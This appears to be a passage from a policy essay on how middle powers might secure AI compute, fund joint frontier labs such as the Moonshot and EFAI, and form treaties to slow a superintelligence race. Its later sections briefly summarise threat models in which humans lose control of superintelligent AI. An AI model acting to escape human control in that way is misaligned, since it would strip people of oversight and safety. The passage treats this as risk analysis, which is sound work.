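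The ranking could therefore change easily. With a one-year delay, the United States would fall from second place to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. India would rise from fifth to second if it built a year faster. A long war in the Gulf could push the Emirates down to sixth. The model depends on uncertain assumptions about revenue, and much of the industry's data is private, so the ranking is less reliable than the finding that speed matters most.

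Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that governments should shorten permitting and grid queues instead of subsidising a profitable industry. They expect the gigafactories to put money into projects that will take much longer than commercial ones. This is convincing as a judgement about returns, but the model measures what a data centre is worth to its owner and leaves out what a public machine might be worth to a government that lost access to American services.

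The paper's wider proposal, published four days before the June cut-off, is a loose coalition of democracies led by the United States. Members would speed up approvals for one another's investments, jointly subsidise weak parts of the supply chain and cooperate on safety research. This might get more data centres built in Canada or Finland, but it would not protect either country from a decision in Washington.

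### The 15% target

In the default forecast of Europe 2031, European AI compute grows from 2.3 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to more than 17 in 2031. Europe's share of the world total rises to 8% in 2028, then falls to slightly under 5% because the United States builds faster. Countries outside Europe, excluding the United States and China, reach about 10%, thanks to large projects in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. Together, middle powers would host about 15%, as much as China, though American companies would use a good deal of it.

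The European forecast of 17 gigawatts depends on a few projects. AI World's *Where is European AI compute heading?* (2026) counted 101 projects in the underlying data, and the ten largest account for more than half of the planned capacity. One Dutch site may be counted twice, as a private project and as a future gigafactory. AI World also puts France at 2.4 gigawatts, or 35% of Europe's capacity, which implies a total of under 7 gigawatts, not 17. Juijn and colleagues put France's share at 24%.

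Meeting their 15% target for 2031 would take about 56 gigawatts, out of a world total of 373. At full load, that capacity would use about 490 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, somewhat more than France uses now. The seven gigafactories at their minimum full size would supply less than one gigawatt, under 2% of the target. Private companies would have to build almost all the rest, and much of it would not be available for governments to pool.

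Because chips are scarce, Juijn and colleagues expect Europe's gain to come mostly from the United States, whose share would fall by about nine percentage points, while China's would fall by 1.5. Europe would also get some chips that would otherwise go to the Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

### Gulf money and European customers

In AGSI's *A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI*, Jesse Marks argues that the Gulf states could be partners instead of competitors. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates need customers for their data centres, and the conditions on American chips limit whom they may serve. European AI companies are suitable customers because they raise fewer American concerns about Chinese access. Iranian attacks on data centres have also given Gulf investors a reason to invest some of their money elsewhere.

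Some of this is already happening. In June the Emirati fund MGX, the French state bank Bpifrance and Mistral announced plans to expand a network of French data centres to as much as 3 gigawatts, with priority access for Mistral. In September the Emirates announced a €40 billion investment package for Germany that includes about 1 gigawatt of new capacity.

Mistral's priority access to a large site is more useful to a model developer than the best-efforts clause in the gigafactory tender. But the partners are investors who expect a return, and a French developer would depend on an Emirati fund as well as on American suppliers. Using data centres in the Gulf itself would add the risk of war. In March Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain.

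### Pooling for use

Governments can pool compute more easily to run a model than to train one. In September 2025 two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, an open-weight model with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages using a public supercomputer called Alps, and published the training data and methods. They estimated that training the largest version would take about 90 days on 4,096 of the machine's more than 10,000 processors. That is a large training run for a public machine, though small compared with those for frontier models.

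The Public AI Inference Utility, a nonprofit project, lets people outside Switzerland use Apertus without running it themselves. It offers a free chat website and an interface for programmers, and forwards each request to servers that public computing centres and companies have donated. It has also served a model from Singapore's national AI programme.

This works across borders because a single request needs few processors. At two bytes per parameter, the largest Apertus model takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a few chips in one server. A server in Switzerland and another in Australia can therefore answer different users without communicating with each other. Sharing also evens out demand, since European machines that are little used at night can serve users in Asia, where it is daytime.

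The OECD post compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. It concludes that countries should share the cost of training but run inference themselves, because inference grows with the number of users and each country can pay for its own. This makes sense for large countries, but a small one may prefer to join a shared service if its funding is reliable. Donated servers are a weak basis for a hospital or a tax office. A shared service would also offer only models well behind the best American ones unless somebody trained a better one to run on it.

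### American chips

Nearly all of these plans rely on American-designed processors. Jupiter and Alps run on Nvidia chips, and Alice Recoque will use AMD's. Quartz (2026) reported that gigafactory bidders may buy hardware from Europe or from what the Commission calls like-minded countries. The Commission has also signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to give bidders access to chips, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*.

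EuroHPC JU requires that a European company lead each gigafactory project, that operating data stay in the EU, and that a European software system be running within four years of opening. It only encourages bidders to consider European chips, and only for the expansion phase. These rules would make it harder for an American court or agency to reach a gigafactory's data, but they cannot make the US government approve a shipment of chips. A letter of intent from Nvidia does not bind the Commerce Department, which can require an export licence even for chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

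A US export ban would leave installed processors running, but it would let Washington block later orders. Operators replace computing equipment every three to six years, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The gigafactories will need new chips sooner, because they are due to add about 63% of their minimum capacity in the expansion phase. Washington could allow the first delivery and then refuse the second, after Europe had paid for the buildings and power lines. A joint frontier lab would face the same risk with a much larger order.

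## Building a frontier lab together

A joint frontier lab, paid for and governed by several states, would need far more chips than a gigafactory. It would also need a large team of researchers working to one plan, which a shared supercomputer does not provide. Between January 2025 and June 2026, policy researchers published four detailed designs for such a lab, all based on the assumption that no middle power can afford one alone. The designs differ on whether the lab should copy the American developers' methods. Only two include a full budget, and one would cost more than ten times as much as the other.

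### Four designs

The name "CERN for AI" refers to the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states have run together since the 1950s. *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, estimated the cost of such a lab in 2024. *Building CERN for AI*, published in early 2025 by the International Center for Future Generations (now the Centre for Future Generations), set out a plan for running it. The lab would aim to build general-purpose AI that people can trust. Juijn and colleagues advised against competing with American companies using the same methods, because those companies have better machines and years of secret progress. The lab would instead fund several neglected ideas, such as AI systems with mathematical limits on what they can do. Most would fail, but the think tank argued that the investment could still pay off if one in ten succeeded.

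Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Airbus for AI*, doubt that a research institution would produce anything people use. In July 2025 ChatGPT had about 80% of the world market for consumer chatbots, while Mistral's Le Chat had less than 4% even in France. The paper calls for a company with one product and one brand. Its model is Airbus, which France and Germany created because their separate aircraft makers could not compete with Boeing. Britain and Spain joined later. The governments supplied money and promised to buy the planes, and each country built a different part.

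*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, November 2025), by 29 researchers and policy specialists including Yoshua Bengio, makes a broader case for a partnership. Its goal is models at or near the frontier that are also reliable enough for sensitive work. Leicht's *The Moonshot*, written days after the June 2026 cut-off, has the narrowest aim. The lab would match the best American models with the methods American developers already use, because no other method has reached the frontier.

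| Design | Purpose | Members | Who decides | Who owns the model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Center for Future Generations: CERN for AI | Research on trustworthy AI | EU and EEA states, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | A board of national politicians sets strategy; managers run the lab | The lab, which publishes, licenses or hosts it depending on the danger | €30–35 billion over three years |
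| Tan and colleagues: Airbus for AI | Products that compete with ChatGPT | Ten named countries and others, starting with two to four labs | Company managers, under a structure still to be chosen | Each country's own lab or company owns its adapted version | About $150,000 of compute for a first product; no total |
| Abecassis and colleagues: the blueprint | Reliable models at or near the frontier | Unnamed "bridge powers" | Member states oversee appointed managers | The founders choose; the authors assume licences | Tens of billions for infrastructure; no total |
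| Leicht: *The Moonshot* | Parity with the best American models | EU, Canada and Australia at first | About seven founders run a company; each state appoints a senior liaison | The states, as shareholders | $486–511 billion over four years |

### Control of the lab and its models

CERN for AI, a think tank's proposal for a frontier lab, would put politicians on the lab's board. It argues that governments will try to influence such a lab anyway, so they should do it openly and only on strategy. Full members would vote and see sensitive work, while partial members would get only low-security projects. The lab would have the same legal form as EuroHPC JU, which was operating ten months after it was proposed. But a frontier lab could not work if it hired as slowly as EuroHPC JU, which the EU's auditors found had reached only 36 staff in 2023. EuroHPC JU blamed the shortfall partly on the difficulty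 of recruiting specialists.

Tan and colleagues worry more about governments using the company to favour their own industries. They cite Gaia-X, a European cloud project that fell into infighting. They therefore reject permanent national quotas and want a plan for closing the company if it does not deliver. Leicht would keep governments out of the technical work altogether. Each country would appoint a "czar", a senior official with a small expert team, to explain the lab to ministers and warn the lab when it was about to cross a political red line.

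Ownership of the model would matter most if the partners fell out or a member lost access to the lab's servers. Tan and colleagues propose that the partners share pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Each national lab would then adapt the model to its own language and needs and run it at home, much as national airlines buy and fly Airbus planes. A country that left would keep a working model but miss the next one. Under Leicht's plan, a member would own shares in a company whose data centres might be in other countries. Those shares could become valuable, but they would not keep services such as a hospital's AI running during a dispute.

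CERN for AI falls in between. The lab would publish its models by default, so anyone could keep a copy. If a model were too dangerous to publish, the lab would license it to vetted companies, and it would keep the most dangerous models on its own servers. A government would probably need those last models most in a crisis, but it could not hold copies of them.

### Five arguments for pooling

Abecassis and colleagues give five reasons why a partnership could reach the frontier.

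- **Compute.** Members can split the fixed cost of training. The authors forecast that the most expensive training run would rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the leading cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion.
- **Talent.** Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. A well-funded public project might bring many of them home.
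- **Data.** Most training text is public, but developers pay experts heavily to write and check examples. Members could share that cost and add data that their companies and ministries hold.
- **Different bets.** A partnership need not match American spending if it concentrates on better algorithms, for instance for reasoning, and shares one pre-trained model among many projects.
- **Reliability.** Banks, hospitals and power companies want AI they can control and trust, and the authors think current products do not meet that demand.

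The compute argument has held up worst. The authors counted on five gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, but the first will probably open in the second half of 2028. The partners also started far behind. By the authors' own data, the G7 countries other than the United States had 79,000 H100-equivalents in known large clusters in October 2025, about 7% of the American total.

The figure of 87 researchers is less impressive than it looks. It comes from Google Scholar and includes anyone born outside the United States and China, so it counts a French researcher who has spent 20 years in California. Citation counts also favor famous older papers, but a new lab would mainly need engineers who know how the leading developers train models today, and many of them publish little.

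The reliability argument has become stronger since it was published. American companies can also make dependable models, but since June 2026 they have been unable to promise foreign customers that the US government won't cut off access. A joint lab could promise a bank in Milan continued access, as long as the lab's own chips kept running.

Abecassis and colleagues add that the money would not be wasted if the lab failed to reach the frontier, because members would still gain researchers who return home, good data and more capable ministries. Leicht disagrees, arguing that countries can get such benefits more cheaply and that only a frontier model would protect them from a government that denied them access to its own models.

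### The Moonshot's budget

Leicht estimates that a joint lab would need about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips over four years, which would draw 5 to 6 gigawatts. That is more than twice what all of Europe's AI data centres will draw at the end of 2026. The estimate starts from the computing power that one major American developer has already scheduled, and assumes that the joint lab would serve fewer customers but need more compute for research. Leicht admits to being no expert on data centres and claims only to have the right order of magnitude.

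| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Domestic political support | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI firms | 25 |
| Rented compute until the data centres open | 25 |
| Energy | 13 |
| Foreign AI agents | 3 |
| **Total** | **486–511** |

Leicht's biggest cost item, divided by 3 million chips, comes to $92,000 to $100,000 per chip, including the chip's share of the building, cooling and networking. The 2024 budget by Juijn and colleagues allowed €24.5 billion for 200,000 "superchips" with two Blackwell chips each, or about €61,000 ($70,000) per chip. Leicht's price is 30–45% higher partly because an inexperienced buyer would have to pay extra for construction expertise and compete for chips in high demand.

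The two budgets differ far more on pay. Both cover about 3,000 people. Juijn and colleagues assumed average pay of €500,000 a year, while Leicht's $65 billion works out at about $5 million per person per year. American developers pay largely in shares that may become very valuable, and a public lab would have to replace them with cash. Leicht's total includes at least $10 billion to compensate new staff for shares they would forfeit by leaving their previous employers.

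Some of the smaller figures do not add up. Leicht budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but their pay of $5–8 million a year each comes to only $3–4.8 billion over four years. The energy item includes $3 billion for electricity, which would run the finished data centres for only about a year at the price Juijn and colleagues assumed. Correcting both would change the total by a few billion dollars.

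The $80 billion for political support would pay for cheaper electricity for households and industry, payments to regions that host data centres, and compensation for people the project harms. Leicht calls this "effectively a package of bribes" but thinks the project would not survive several elections without it. The $25 billion for existing firms would buy roughly half of the middle powers' AI sector, including teams from companies such as Mistral and Cohere. Leicht would not build the lab around any of these companies because none has come close to the frontier. McNeil (2026) likewise reported in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* that Mistral had not kept pace with OpenAI or the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

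At about $125 billion a year, the project would cost roughly 0.5% of the combined economic output of the EU, Canada and Australia. That is affordable, and the states would own a company that might be worth a great deal. But the $500 billion budget covers only the first four years. Leicht writes that reaching the frontier would help for about three months, after which the lab would have to keep up with competitors that earn tens of billions from customers. Governments would probably have to keep subsidising it.

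### The coercion shield

The project would need American chips, and the US government could refuse to let Nvidia sell them. Leicht thinks it probably would, since it has just restricted foreigners' access to models. The US government might even treat allies more harshly than China. It sells chips to China partly because it fears that a ban would push Chinese companies to make their own, and it has no such fear about Europe.

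In response, Leicht proposes a "coercion shield". If Washington stopped the chip sales, the coalition would stop supplying what American chip companies need, such as EUV machines, raw materials and, if South Korea joined, memory. The threat is aimed at Nvidia as much as at the government. Nvidia wants many customers and depends on a steady supply of parts, so it would have good reason to lobby for the sales to continue, and it has more influence in Washington than Anthropic does.

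Using chokepoints this way is more promising than using them to make a general demand for access to AI. The coalition would ask Washington only to let a profitable trade continue, and American officials who expect the project to fail would have little reason to risk their own chip supply to stop it. The threat would come from the whole coalition, so the Dutch would not face retaliation alone.

A ban on chip sales would hurt the project at once, because its plan depends on each delivery, while a ban on new EUV machines would take a year or two to hurt American AI companies. Withholding memory chips would hurt them within weeks or months, but Leicht does not expect South Korea to join. The only fast response left to the coalition would be to withhold ASML's engineers and spare parts, but Taiwan, which has done nothing to Europe, would then suffer damage to its fabs.

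Washington could also slow the project without clearly provoking the coalition, by taking nine months to approve each licence or letting Nvidia serve American customers first when chips are scarce. The coalition would struggle to agree to cut off ASML's customers over a slow licence. The project could reduce this danger by buying as many chips as possible before Washington took it seriously, since chips already in European data centres would keep working.

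The shield does not cover the AI coding agents the lab would need from America. Agents now write much of the code at leading developers, and a new lab would have to rent them from its competitors until it had its own. Leicht budgets $3 billion for this over 18 months but notes that Anthropic already limits the use of its best models for building rival ones. This is a small part of the budget, but a refusal to sell would slow the whole project.

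### Why not settle for second place?

A fast-follower is a developer that stays a roughly constant time behind the frontier, as Mistral and several Chinese companies have tried to do. A fast-follower costs much less than a frontier lab, so European governments tend to see it as the sensible compromise. Leicht argues that it solves the wrong problem in either of two futures.

If the United States keeps selling its best models, a follower lab is unnecessary, because a country can import those models and spend its money on using them well. If the United States withholds them, a follower can no longer keep up. It could not train on the outputs of models it cannot use, and it might not know what they can do, while the leaders would use their private coding agents to pull further ahead. Abecassis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. They expect national security agencies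 to stop the release of the strongest open-weight models and the leaders' profits to fund an ever larger lead.

The argument is weaker for the cases in between, such as the 18-day cut-off of June 2026 or the ration of American AI in Europe 2031. A domestic model some months behind the frontier would have been a useful substitute during the cut-off and would have made a longer one less threatening. Leicht concedes that followers weaken American leverage a little and let companies train models on confidential data. Leicht supports encouraging them through ordinary economic policy, but objects to presenting one as the answer to a locked frontier.

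Leicht does not expect anyone to build the Moonshot, mainly for political reasons. Its supporters would have to ask cautious governments for $500 billion and stake their own political futures on a technology those governments still consider speculative. Leicht is also unsure that the locked frontier will ever come. The essay is meant both as a plan and to show what a serious plan would cost, and Leicht still prefers access deals.

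### What Europe and Canada have started

Europe's first real joint lab looks much more like a CERN for AI. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission on 2 December 2026, according to *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), a statement from the French president's office. The initiative will create a non-profit lab that combines public computing time with private money. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that initial funding is over €1 billion, that work will start in the second quarter of 2027, and that the aim is to rely less on American and Chinese providers.

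The governments have not yet settled what each will contribute, according to Paperjam's *IA*, a report from Luxembourg. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an automated summary of a French news report, gives a figure of 100 million processor hours a year and reports that the lab will study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world.

If that figure is right, EFAI would have the equivalent of about 11,400 processors running all year, a little under half of the Jupiter supercomputer. Tan and colleagues assume a price of about $1.50 per processor hour, which would make the computing time worth $150 million a year. With the private money, EFAI would have about $330 million a year, or 0.3% of what the Moonshot would spend.

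Leicht had criticised this kind of project in June, before EFAI existed. Leicht's essay describes EU institutions shrinking bold plans into underfunded basic research that would produce results only after American superintelligence had arrived. Leicht also regards new kinds of AI as long shots, since a rich American lab would probably find any breakthrough first. That is a fair objection to EFAI as protection against a cut-off, but EFAI is good value as a research institute, because a handful of companies now choose most of the directions in AI and a €1 billion lab can afford to try others.

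The founders' ambitions sound larger than their budget. At the close of the Paris conference, President Macron said he was convinced that Europeans "can win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. Eight large European companies also promised at the conference to work together on AI projects. All seven founding states belong to the EU, so the lab lacks Canada's and Britain's researchers, whom the CERN for AI design included from the start.

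Canada has meanwhile backed one company, with a stake of up to $1.6 billion in Cohere. This fits the Airbus design, in which Tan and colleagues name Cohere as a possible Canadian partner. A stake can also help prevent a foreign takeover like the one in Finland, where the American chipmaker AMD bought Silo AI, which had trained models on public supercomputers. But Canada's stake is far too small to pay for a frontier lab. Leicht notes that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent a single data centre complex, so Canada's whole investment would cover about five weeks of that rent.

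### Algorithms, compute and secrecy

On 4 December 2026, two days after EFAI's launch, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures that bear on all these budgets. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* attributes most of the recent growth in what models can do to better algorithms. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders have usually overestimated their training compute.

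This makes one part of catching up, the computing for a training run, look cheap. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 83 million H100 processor-hours if developers get a third of the chips' top speed. At $1.50 an hour, that costs $125 million, which EFAI's yearly allowance would cover. Abecassis and colleagues forecast that the most expensive run of 2026 will cost $1.1 billion.

However, the final training run is only the last step. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers find better algorithms by running huge numbers of experiments. Leicht makes the same point about DeepSeek, whose famously low training cost figures leave out earlier experiments. Labs have often built a large model first even when the result was a small one. In 2024 Juijn and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini was roughly as good as the original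 GPT-4 and 100 to 200 times cheaper, but that OpenAI had needed to build the larger model first.

The new methods are also secret. Abecassis and colleagues note that leading developers rely on trade secrets instead of patents, which would make their inventions public. A lab with older methods needs more chips to compensate. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability sixfold each year. To match a model that its rival trained with 10²⁶ operations, a lab one year behind would need 6 × 10²⁶, which would take EFAI five years. A lab two years behind would need 3.6 × 10²⁷, which would take EFAI 30 years. The Moonshot's 3 million chips could do it in about 17 days, if the older methods still worked at that scale.

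Kaplan's statement therefore implies that catching up is cheaper for a lab that knows the current methods and much harder for a small lab that doesn't. The Moonshot's $65 billion for staff also seems more important than its share of the budget suggests. Leicht wants to hire mostly from the leading American developers because their former employees bring the methods with them, and calls this a partly legal form of industrial espionage. Such hiring may not work for much longer, because developers increasingly keep their teams separate and let AI agents do work that once required people to share what they knew.

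EFAI could avoid the problem by inventing its own methods, but it would still have to compete for people who can do that. Its private funding is about €160 million a year. At the $5–8 million a year that Leicht would pay senior researchers, that would cover 23 to 36 of them and no one else.

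## Using a coalition to slow or stop superintelligence

A joint lab would add another developer to the race for superintelligence. Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, and ControlAI, a campaign group that opposes building superintelligence, want middle powers to use their economic weight to end the race. *Modelling the Geopolitics of AI*, which they published in late 2025, predicts how the race would end if nobody intervened. A later paper sets out a treaty to stop the race.

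### The Vassal's Wager

The forecast mainly assumes that once AI does most of the work of designing better AI, whoever has the best system also improves fastest, so the leader's advantage can only grow. Eventually it becomes a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to overpower every other state. Both superpowers foresee this and spend heavily on their AI programmes. Conjecture and ControlAI think such a race can end in three ways: one state dominates all the others, humans lose control of the AI and die or lose power permanently, or the state that is behind attacks the leader's AI programme and starts a great-power war. War is more likely if rivals can easily observe or predict progress, because the state that is behind can then tell when it will soon be too late to act.

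Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for an American race to superintelligence also imply a high risk of war and loss of control. Those reasons are that superintelligence would bring decisive military power and that states put survival first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the winner of a race could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy".

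A middle power cannot win such a race or stop it alone. It can side with one superpower, a strategy that Conjecture and ControlAI call the Vassal's Wager. The wager succeeds only if the superpower wins, keeps control of its AI, avoids a war and then respects the sovereignty of an ally that can no longer resist it. If, for illustration, these had chances of 60%, 80%, 80% and 70%, the wager would succeed 27% of the time. At 90% each, it would succeed 66% of the time.

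The assumption that a lead can only grow may be wrong, because a lagging developer can hire the leader's staff, steal its methods or buy more chips for experiments. If several states reached superintelligence at about the same time, perhaps none would dominate, and a middle power could still play one off against another. Conjecture and ControlAI accept that their forecast becomes much less certain if AI stops improving before it can automate research. Even then, they expect middle powers to lose diplomatic influence if companies in the superpowers automate large parts of middle powers' economies.

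### The proposed treaty

Governments could sign the treaty at any time, but it would take effect only when the signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Until then, a country could show that it was willing to act without antagonising a superpower or paying for sanctions too weak to work.

Once the treaty took effect, members would impose comprehensive controls on exports of AI-related hardware and software to non-members, and would restrict imports of AI services from them. Conjecture and ControlAI cite the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents. Washington and Moscow supported both of those treaties, but this one would initially lack their support. The 1997 treaty against landmines is a closer comparison, because Canada led the negotiations without the great powers. The United States, China and Russia never joined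 it.

The treaty would also define red lines for AI research and set a penalty for crossing each. As a state crossed more dangerous lines without accepting inspection, members would move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. They would act together so that the offender knew what to expect and its retaliation did not fall on one country.

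In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence, since the treaty would treat the most dangerous research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack. The UN Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers extend this to imminent attacks, but few would count a training run as one.

Conjecture and ControlAI hope that the coalition would eventually grow enough to make these measures unnecessary. As more countries joined, the disadvantages of staying outside would increase. At some point, one superpower could hurt the other most by joining, and the other would be isolated if it stayed out.

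At first, the restrictions would mainly hurt the coalition's own members. ASML sells most of its machines in Taiwan, South Korea, China and the United States, so it would lose most of its market at once unless Taiwan and South Korea also joined. Members would also restrict their own companies' use of American AI, and most have no equal substitute. The June cut-off affected two models for 18 days, while these restrictions would cover far more models and have no end date.

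### Who would have to sign

The obvious candidates, the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and South Korea, would easily meet the GDP condition, with a combined output of about $33.5 trillion out of a world total of about $117 trillion. But they have only about 735 million people, far short of the roughly 1.65 billion needed to reach 20% of the world's 8.2 billion. The table uses rounded 2025 estimates at market exchange rates.

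| Signatories | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Would the treaty take effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea | 29% | 9% | No |
| The same, plus India | 32% | 27% | Yes |
| The same without India, plus Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 32% | 21% | Yes |
| EU and India only | 22% | 23% | Yes |

Adding more rich democracies would not help much. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, put the combined population of a group of 14 larger democracies at 844 million, about 10% of the world's.

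India could therefore decide whether the treaty takes effect. Without India, the five would need to add countries with about 910 million people in total. Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil together have about 990 million, so all four would have to sign. If Indonesia refused, adding Bangladesh would not make up the difference.

These countries have less to withhold from AI developers than the Netherlands or South Korea, and many of their people are poor enough to gain a great deal from cheap AI services. Conjecture and ControlAI would be asking them to restrict those services and risk American and Chinese retaliation over a danger that few of their politicians discuss. India is moving closer to the United States on this issue. In November 2026 it signed a declaration on safeguarding sensitive AI technology with the United States, Japan, South Korea and Britain, according to *UAE signs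 San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026).

The thresholds also leave out chokepoints. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea together have about 6% of world GDP and 2% of its population, so the treaty could take effect without them, and its export controls would then have little effect. Taiwan could use its factories to stop the supply of AI processors fastest, but it would struggle to join any treaty because few governments recognise it. The treaty could also require that its signatories together supply, say, most of the world's high-bandwidth memory and EUV machines before it takes effect. But this would give South Korea and the Netherlands a veto, and both would come under heavy American pressure to use it.

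### The objection that there is no way back

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht praises Conjecture and ControlAI for being honest about what it would take for middle powers to stop the race. Leicht agrees that nothing milder than their plan would work, but objects that it has "no off-ramps and great rewards for defection" and concludes that middle powers cannot stop the race. A member that has embargoed the United States cannot easily restore its old relationship, while Washington can offer any single member a generous deal to leave. Leicht also thinks the plan asks governments to use scarce influence on a global mission instead of their own country's interests, and that merely promoting it would damage the safety movement's reputation in Washington.

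One of the plan's authors responded to a similar criticism in an online discussion, conceding that Washington could press members one by one and that the first version of the plan had not dealt with this. The author suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect, but put more weight on conviction, arguing that a government would be hard to tempt away if it expected even a successful American superintelligence to end its country's independence.

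An example with invented numbers supports this emphasis. Suppose a member's yearly output is 100, Washington offers it benefits worth 10 to leave, and the coalition fines defectors 4, so leaving brings a net gain of 6. A government certain that the race will ruin its country might value that loss at 1,000, or ten years of output. It should stay if its membership raises the chance of stopping the race by more than 0.6 percentage points (6 ÷ 1,000). A government that sees a 5% risk of ruin would put the expected loss at 50 and would need a rise of more than 12 points. Doubling the fine would lower that threshold only to 4 points, still well above 0.6, so in this example conviction matters more than the penalty.

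That conviction would have to last for years, through changes of government in many countries. The fines would also be hard to enforce, since a defector could replace some of its lost trade by trading more with the United States, and every embargo also hurts the members that impose it.

Timing is an even harder problem. Economic pressure works best early, while the superpowers still see superintelligence as distant and uncertain. But most governments will probably believe in the danger only once AI is visibly close to superintelligence, and by then a superpower may accept enormous losses for a chance of total victory. Conjecture and ControlAI acknowledge this and propose more extreme measures for that stage, but their own forecast undermines those measures. They expect that Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay the superpowers' programmes, but that the superpowers would probably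 build domestic supply chains within a handful of years. They also call nuclear deterrence of AI development "exceedingly shaky", because the red lines would be vague and the response could not be gradual.

Another weakness is that the first superpower to join the coalition to hurt its rival would probably be China, which trails the United States in AI and so would gain more from a halt. Japan and South Korea would then be enforcing an embargo alongside China against the United States, which protects them from China.

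Conjecture and ControlAI are right that a middle power that shares their view of the race should want to stop it. But a poor wager is still the better choice if the coalition is even less likely to succeed. *AI 2040* gives a slowdown led by Washington and Beijing little chance, and one forced on both from outside looks even less likely. A serious AI accident could change this quickly by convincing many governments at once, and it would then be useful to have a draft of the treaty ready.

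### Starting with Washington and Beijing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, wants the United States and China to go first. Its plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would have them lead a coalition that halts dangerous AI research, possibly for decades. Conjecture and ControlAI designed their treaty partly to push countries into an inspection system like the one in MIRI's plan.

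Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and having inspectors approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site. At a third of their top speed, 16 H100s would need about six years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a hidden cluster of the permitted size could not do much harm.

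Better algorithms would weaken such a limit on training compute. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability sixfold each year, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would, after three years, achieve what takes about 2 × 10²⁶ today. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research into better algorithms, though such research is harder to detect than a data centre.

MIRI's *Summary* of the plan mentions a procedure for orderly withdrawal, which partly answers the objection that members could not turn back. But it accepts a right to narrow cyber and military operations against facilities that develop superintelligence. The two plans differ more in who would have to act first than in how far they would go.

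Whether the superpowers would want such a deal depends on what they expect to gain from winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to model this choice, varying factors such as the size of the winner's advantage and the degree of uncertainty. Under some conditions, a moratorium is in each superpower's own interest. The room for one looks limited now, but there are signs that this is changing. Middle powers could influence the choice without threatening anyone, for example by showing that the risks are real or by making cheating easier to detect.

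### Testing, verifying and mediating

Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* lists independent testing and neutral verification among the roles open to middle powers. Testing is the more familiar role, since Britain set up the first AI safety institute and other countries copied it. If institutes in several countries tested the same model with the same methods, a developer would find it harder to dismiss a bad result, and Washington and Beijing might trust the shared findings more than each other's claims. But the institutes need access to the models, which developers can refuse, and the most capable models may never go on sale.

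Neither Washington nor Beijing would want the other's inspectors in its data centres. Swiss or Singaporean inspectors could instead check how the chips were being used and report only whether the rules had been followed. Scher and colleagues still give the two superpowers their own means of checking, and neither would probably rely on a third country's word for its security. Neutral inspectors would therefore work best as an addition to those checks, especially at sites where a rival's visit would cause a political row.

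Supply-chain countries could also help by tracking the parts they ship. Suppose every AI processor uses eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory and the world's suppliers report shipping 8 million stacks in a year, enough for a million processors. If governments declared only 900,000 processors, inspectors would have to find the remaining 800,000 stacks. South Korea could provide much of this evidence without withholding any memory. It would need only its companies' sales records and either their customers' consent or a law that makes consent unnecessary. Providing this evidence could also bring South Korea influence, since Scher and colleagues' plan would leave room on its governing council for states with specific leverage over AI development.

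Several countries already bring the United States and China together. Singapore gathered researchers from both countries and elsewhere to agree on priorities for safety research. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary on the divisive summit of February 2025, suggests a focus on security risks and a role for states that can build consensus between the major powers. Mediators can offer a venue and draft texts, but this will not produce a deal if neither side wants one.

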